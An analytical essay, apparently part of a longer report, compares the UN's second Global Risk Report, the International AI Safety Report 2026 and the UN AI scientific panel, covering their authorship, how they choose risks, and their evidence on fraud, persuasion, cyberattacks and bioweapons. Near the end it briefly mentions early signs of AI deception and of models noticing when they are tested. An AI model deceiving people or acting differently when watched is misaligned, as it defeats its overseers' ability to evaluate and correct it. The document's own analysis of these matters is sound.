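### What changed in the second edition

Guterres's office released the second edition about three months before its deadline. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that it came out on 15 September 2026, with the same number of risks as the first edition and a new survey. The UN collected about 1,300 responses between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). They came from 155 countries, compared with 136 in the first survey.

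War, which received most of the attention, rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to do serious harm. It could not have risen that far in the ranking by importance, where it was already tenth in 2024. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (allAfrica, 2026), a UN News article, overstates the result in its headline, because respondents still rated inaction on climate change as the most important risk.

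In the survey, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year. This does not mean that the chance of such a war is 36%, and a single respondent's estimate could be much higher or lower.

According to the United Nations, concern about AI, frontier technologies and the concentration of power "rose sharply". AI-related risks entered the ten most important risks in Europe and North America. If nearly half the respondents again came from that region, the change there would have had a large effect on the overall score.

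AI ranked 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness. In 2024 it had tied with geoengineering and technology-driven power concentration on a score of 4.1, in 21st to 23rd place, so confidence in the institutions had probably fallen a little relative to other risks. Cybersecurity rose one place to 26th, and power concentration was 22nd. Geoengineering changed most among the technological risks, dropping to 27th. The statement that the world is least prepared for technological risks therefore rests in large part on the low ranking of geoengineering, which few governments have tried.

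Respondents to the second survey also identified 705 connections between risks. This is evidently about 93% of the 756 possible connections among 28 risks, counting each direction separately (war causing a debt crisis, for example, and a debt crisis causing war). How often respondents named each connection is much more informative, and the link between geopolitical tensions and war was again the strongest.

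Biorisks and new pandemics fell further in importance than any other risks, and both dropped out of the top ten in every region. The UN noted that six years had passed since the Covid-19 pandemic. It also warned that environmental risks had become less visible without becoming less dangerous, and the same is probably true of disease.

Specialists had reason to become more worried about biology in the two years between the UN surveys. In that time, AI matched leading virologists on a laboratory test, a result that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had treated as a sign of much greater danger. Respondents to the second survey may have had natural disease in mind, which is most of what the biorisks entry covers. A separate question about deliberate outbreaks would show whether they were less worried about those too.

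## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Respondents to the UN's first risk survey thought international institutions were unusually bad at identifying risks from AI. Two groups of scientists now identify these risks for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, chairs one, the International AI Safety Report, and co-chairs the other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both groups synthesize existing research, so readers can check their claims against the studies they cite.

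### Who writes the Safety Report

In November 2023, the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, asked for a shared assessment of advanced AI. The first result, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), appeared in May 2024. It covered general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks, and warned that research on the subject was "not yet settled science". The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. Its 96 contributors wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". They published two shorter updates in autumn 2025. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

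Thirty-three people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* under Bengio, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. The organisers usually mention "over 100" experts, a number that includes advisers. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. An Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, and representatives of civil society and industry then read a complete draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the writers were assessing.

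Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member, according to Bengio's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the report.

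The nominees give technical feedback only, and the writers act on it "where appropriate". Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but cannot block it. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. That makes the summary harder for them to disown later but also gives each of them a chance to soften the wording.

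### Catastrophic-risk researchers on the team

By a rough count, seven of the 33 writers work at organisations that focus mainly on extreme risks or on the safety and governance of advanced AI. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar are at Forethought, Richard Moulange at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Sam Manning at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, Malcolm Murray at SaferAI and Kwan Yee Ng at Concordia AI. None is listed with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Two of the university and independent researchers on the team, David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper behind the World Economic Forum's warning about losing control to AI.

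Several people from earlier reports reappear as advisers or reviewers. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the Forum's AI boxes in 2015 and 2017, is a senior adviser. Anders Sandberg and Miles Brundage, both formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, are among the informal reviewers.

The team also includes prominent sceptics. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University is one of the writers, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. They have argued that AI will probably spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that talk of superintelligence is a poor guide to policy.

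Catastrophic-risk researchers therefore make up a larger share of this team than of any recent Forum board, but a smaller share than of the group behind the UN's 2023 note on escalating hazards. They can also have more influence, because the Safety Report has no scores and the people who write it also help decide which risks it covers.

### The United States stays out

The 29 countries that nominated advisers include China, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back the second. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier versions.

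It is unclear whether they objected to the findings or to international cooperation of this kind. There is some evidence that they objected to the cooperation. Later that month, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

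The refusal probably made little difference to the content, since many of the writers work at American universities and institutes. It matters more for how the report is used, because most of the leading AI companies are American and the US government has not endorsed the process. Support from the other 29 countries is also weaker than it seems, because nominating an adviser does not mean agreeing to the findings, and the report includes a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent any government's views.

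### Choosing risks without ranking them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include ordinary errors and loss of control, while systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, come from the widespread use of AI. The report therefore treats misuse and loss of control separately, unlike the Forum's and the UN's surveys.

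The report does not rank the risks. The writers warn that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely, severe or in need of action. They explain that the evidence ranges from documented frauds to theoretical arguments about systems that do not exist yet. They also note that their categories overlap, and they make no policy recommendations. The edition includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, but these cover what AI will be able to do, not how much harm it will cause.

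These are good reasons, since a ranking would have to compare a count of fraud cases with a judgement about extinction. But the writers still had to decide what to cover and at what length. Malicious use takes up 26 of the 51 pages on specific risks. In 2026 the writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. A government official who reads only this report could easily conclude that misuse is about half of the problem.

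The evidence for each kind of misuse is quite different:

| Malicious use | Main evidence | The writers' confidence | Change since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other criminal content | Reported incidents, surveys, tests of whether people recognise fakes | High that it happens, low on how often | Fakes are harder to recognise |
| Manipulation | Experiments on people's opinions | High for experiments, low for real life | More evidence, especially on long and personal conversations |
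| Cyberattacks | Competitions, benchmarks, companies' reports on attackers | High that attackers use AI, low on how much harm it adds | Better performance and more documented attacks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge tests, a few controlled studies | High that AI gives relevant information, low on the effect in practice | More capable models, and extra safeguards on some of them |

### Fraud and manipulation

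Criminals have used cloned voices and fake video to trick companies into transferring millions, and to take smaller sums from people who thought they were helping a relative. The International AI Safety Report describes such cases as well documented but the data on their frequency as limited. It relies partly on an OECD database in which monthly reports of harmful AI-generated content have risen since 2021. Such a count can rise because the press pays more attention, and it can also be too low because victims are often too embarrassed to report fraud.

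The clearest change since the previous edition is that AI-generated fakes have become more convincing. In one study, people who had a five-minute text conversation with an AI model took it for a human 77% of the time. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speakers 80% of the time. Even with warning labels, people correctly identified only 21.6% of AI-generated videos, up from 10.7% without labels.

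The evidence on manipulation comes mainly from experiments that measure people's opinions before and after they read AI-written text or talk to an AI system. In a trivia experiment, AI changed people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for ordinary people trying to persuade them. In a study of political propaganda, AI-written text shifted opinion by 21.2 points, nearly as much as the 23 points for real propaganda written by professionals.

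The report expresses much less confidence that this happens outside the laboratory, where people also hear competing views and a persuader must first reach an audience, which often costs more than producing the text. The report also cites a finding that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if people usually mistake AI text for human writing, some of the other 99% may have come from AI too.

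### Cyberattacks

The International AI Safety Report finds "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. According to the report, it is unclear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because better detection could also explain a rise in reported attacks.

They judge AI's contribution separately for each type of attack. AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes, for example, but its role in data and password theft seems limited. This is a more careful use of evidence than a single score for "cyber insecurity", but readers cannot tell what probability "very likely" means. The UN's climate panel avoids this problem by defining the term as a probability of at least 90%.

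Of the 14 sources quoted in that comparison, 11 carry the asterisk that marks material from companies. AI developers and security firms can see attacks that academics cannot, so their evidence is hard to replace. But they have products to sell and reputations to protect, and outsiders can rarely check their accounts.

Some results are less impressive in the full text than in the summary. The summary describes an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The chapter explains that competition organisers had planted those vulnerabilities, though the agent also found some unintended ones. AI performance was also uneven. One system came in the top 3% in a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

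The largest change since January 2025 was the spying campaign Anthropic reported that November, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at the main decisions. According to the International AI Safety Report, AI was not known to have carried out an entire attack without human help.

AI improved quickly after the report came out. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published five months later, reports that the best score on CyberGym had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. CyberGym tests whether AI can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The panel also reports that Firefox's makers, using advanced AI, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% rise, but its figures imply at least 1,300%.

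These uses were defensive, since finding a bug before attackers do helps people repair it. The same skill would also help an attacker, which is why Anthropic limited access to Mythos, the model used in several of the panel's examples.

### Biological and chemical weapons

In this area, the writers have good evidence of what AI systems know but little evidence of what people could do with that knowledge. Leading models match or beat specialists on many tests of relevant expertise. A novice would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much AI lowers those barriers.

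The most direct evidence comes from "uplift" studies. Researchers give one group an AI system and another only the internet, and compare how well they do. For legal and safety reasons, they often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and could have missed a real effect. A more recent study by Anthropic found that a model without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on these substitute tasks. The writers call for larger studies before anyone draws firm conclusions.

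In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections. The International AI Safety Report explains that they did so because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice cause harm. That is a much lower standard of proof than showing that a model does help. It is a reasonable standard for a precaution, but a reader could easily mistake the safeguards for evidence of danger.

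The section's writers are also close to some of their sources. They used results from the biological tools index, which Moulange's employer had co-published with RAND, and both organisations reviewed drafts of the Safety Report. In such a small field it would be hard to find competent reviewers with no connection to the research, but few readers will notice the overlap.

### From a persuasion experiment to a UN document

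Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much AI models could shift the opinions of 76,977 people on policy issues. Their experiment is an example of how a finding can change as it moves between reports.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment mainly to support a point about model size. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training made a model about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. The report adds that developers can increase the effect by training a model on whether it convinced people, but gives no figure for the increase.

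The United Nations panel emphasised the second point, with figures that match those from the same experiment. Extra training after a model's initial development raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. These are relative increases. For example, a 51% increase would raise an opinion shift of 8 percentage points to about 12.

The choice of figure matters for policy. The panel's members conclude that almost anyone could use AI for influence on a large scale, because the right training can make small open models as persuasive as leading ones. If persuasion depended mostly on model size, governments could concentrate on the few companies that can afford to train the largest models.

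The panel was also more confident about how persuasive false claims are. The Safety Report treated it as an open question whether AI is equally good at spreading true and false beliefs, but the panel wrote that false claims "proved as persuasive as true ones". The panel may have had newer research, but it does not mention the earlier doubt.

The 51% and 27% figures do not appear in the Safety Report's section on manipulation, so the panel probably took them from the research itself. The two reports share a source here, but there is no evidence that one influenced the other. Hackenburg also informally reviewed the Safety Report, which should have helped its writers describe the experiment correctly.

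The panel's general argument provides better evidence of influence. The Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on AI too early, with measures that may not work, and waiting until the harm is done. The panel adopted the term, cited the Safety Report for it and made it the main point of its section on governance. The panel's reference list includes the 2026 edition twice, once from its website and once as a preprint, so the two entries should be counted as one source.

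### The UN survey that preceded the panel

The UN panel began as a recommendation from the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. For that report, the advisory body surveyed about 350 experts from nearly 70 countries in May 2024, asking how concerned they were that various harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months.

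About seven in ten respondents were concerned or very concerned overall. Intentional harm ranked near the top of their concerns. Roughly three quarters were concerned about states' use of AI in armed conflict, and nearly as many about malicious use by non-state groups.

The survey separated deliberate harm from other harm, and states from other attackers, which the UN's larger survey for its Global Risk Report did not do. But the question was about change, so an expert who thought AI fraud was already terrible and would stay that way should have answered "not concerned". The 18-month period also gave little weight to disasters that might be a decade away. The result is much more useful as a sign of what specialists expected to get worse by the end of 2025 than as a measure of how dangerous each use of AI is.

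### Forty scientists and a non-military mandate

The General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025 by resolution 79/325 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations and will serve until February 2029. The vote to appoint them was 117 to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

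Two of the UN panel's members are American, and two are Chinese. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa chairs the panel with Bengio. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the Safety Report, are also members. Africans hold many more seats on the panel than they had votes in most of the surveys and scans behind other risk reports. Apart from Bengio, few members are known mainly for work on catastrophic risk.

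The members serve in a personal capacity to assess the science, not to regulate (UN News, 2026). They must produce a report every year and may add briefs on particular subjects. The resolution limits them to non-military uses of AI, so the panel cannot cover states' use of AI in armed conflict, the use that most worried the advisory body's experts, or any military work on biological or chemical weapons.

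The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Governments met in Geneva a few days later for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Brookings notes that the report informed the meeting. The panel's members had been in office for less than five months, which may explain why much of the report consists of short bullet points.

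The UN panel's report covers far more than the Safety Report, including farming, education, languages and children's rights, so it has less space for misuse and spreads the subject over several chapters. Cyberattacks get a two-page box. Biological and chemical misuse, which gets seven pages in the Safety Report, appears mainly as one item in a list of evidence gaps. The panel writes there that AI is lowering the expertise needed but that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". Both reports make this point, but only the Safety Report's longer account explains why.

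The panel's account of elections is less consistent. One chapter refers to "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections. A later box is more careful and reflects the evidence better. It describes Romania's annulled presidential election, where the role of a social media platform is in dispute, and notes that some experts reject the idea that AI interfered in such cases.

The panel's members are independent of the companies and most of the researchers they cite, but they summarised existing studies without repeating any of them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, therefore overstated the panel's work when he said, in a statement on the United Nations page, that the report's findings on inequality were now "independently verified".

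### Do the writers give too much weight to speculative risks?

Critics have long complained that warnings about AI escaping human control distract from harms that are already happening. The 2026 Safety Report could strengthen that complaint because it still covers loss of control but no longer covers bias and privacy. Its writers reply that a careful synthesis is most useful where the science is least certain, and that the UN panel covers the wider social effects.

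In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio also defends studying loss of control. He says that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and points to early signs of deception and of models that notice when researchers are testing them. These signs are a good reason to study the risk but weaker evidence that a disaster is likely, and the International AI Safety Report concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause one. The report presents the experts' disagreement without trying to settle it, so a reader who wants a probability must go back to forecasts that differ by large multiples.

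In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe argued that the first edition focused too much on technical fixes, and that a reliable system is not necessarily a safe one. A program can work exactly as designed and still do harm because of how an organisation uses it. This is especially relevant to misuse, where the software may be doing just what the criminal wants. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, which has eight pages on how society can withstand and recover from attacks. His involvement suggests that the organisers were willing to hear from a critic, though it does not prove that he changed the text.

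### Independence from governments

Britain has a large role in the Safety Report. The government's AI Security Institute supplies nine of the 14 members of the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its writers say they nevertheless had full discretion over the content and that the text does not endorse any policy.

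The American refusal supports them to some extent. If the writers had needed every government's approval, they would have had to satisfy the United States or abandon the report, and they did neither. Less visible forms of influence, such as which subjects the organisers consider worth a chapter, are harder to judge. Publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, as the UN's climate panel does, would help outsiders check for it.

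Members of the UN panel also had full discretion over the content of their report, though governments had already used their influence by excluding military AI. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. This allows 40 people from very different countries to publish together, but readers cannot tell which findings they disagreed on.

### Can a yearly report keep up?

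The Safety Report uses evidence published before December 2025, so its newest research was already two months old when the edition came out. In October 2025, its writers had argued that AI was moving "far too fast" for one report a year. They therefore added two updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one on capabilities and another, in November, on safeguards. The UN panel's members also plan to revise their work during the year and issue briefs on urgent subjects.

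The 2026 edition still became outdated quickly. It reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November 2026, the research group METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). METR's standard is easier to meet than "reliably", since it requires a model to succeed only half the time, but that explains only part of the difference.

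More frequent updates can keep the figures on AI's abilities fairly current, but they help less with evidence of harm, which takes longer to produce. By the time researchers have recruited people for an uplift study, run it and analysed the results, the model they tested may be obsolete. The International AI Safety Report found this problem with the earlier studies of biological misuse. Testing the same group of people with each new model as it appears would be expensive, but it would give later editions more recent evidence to synthesise.
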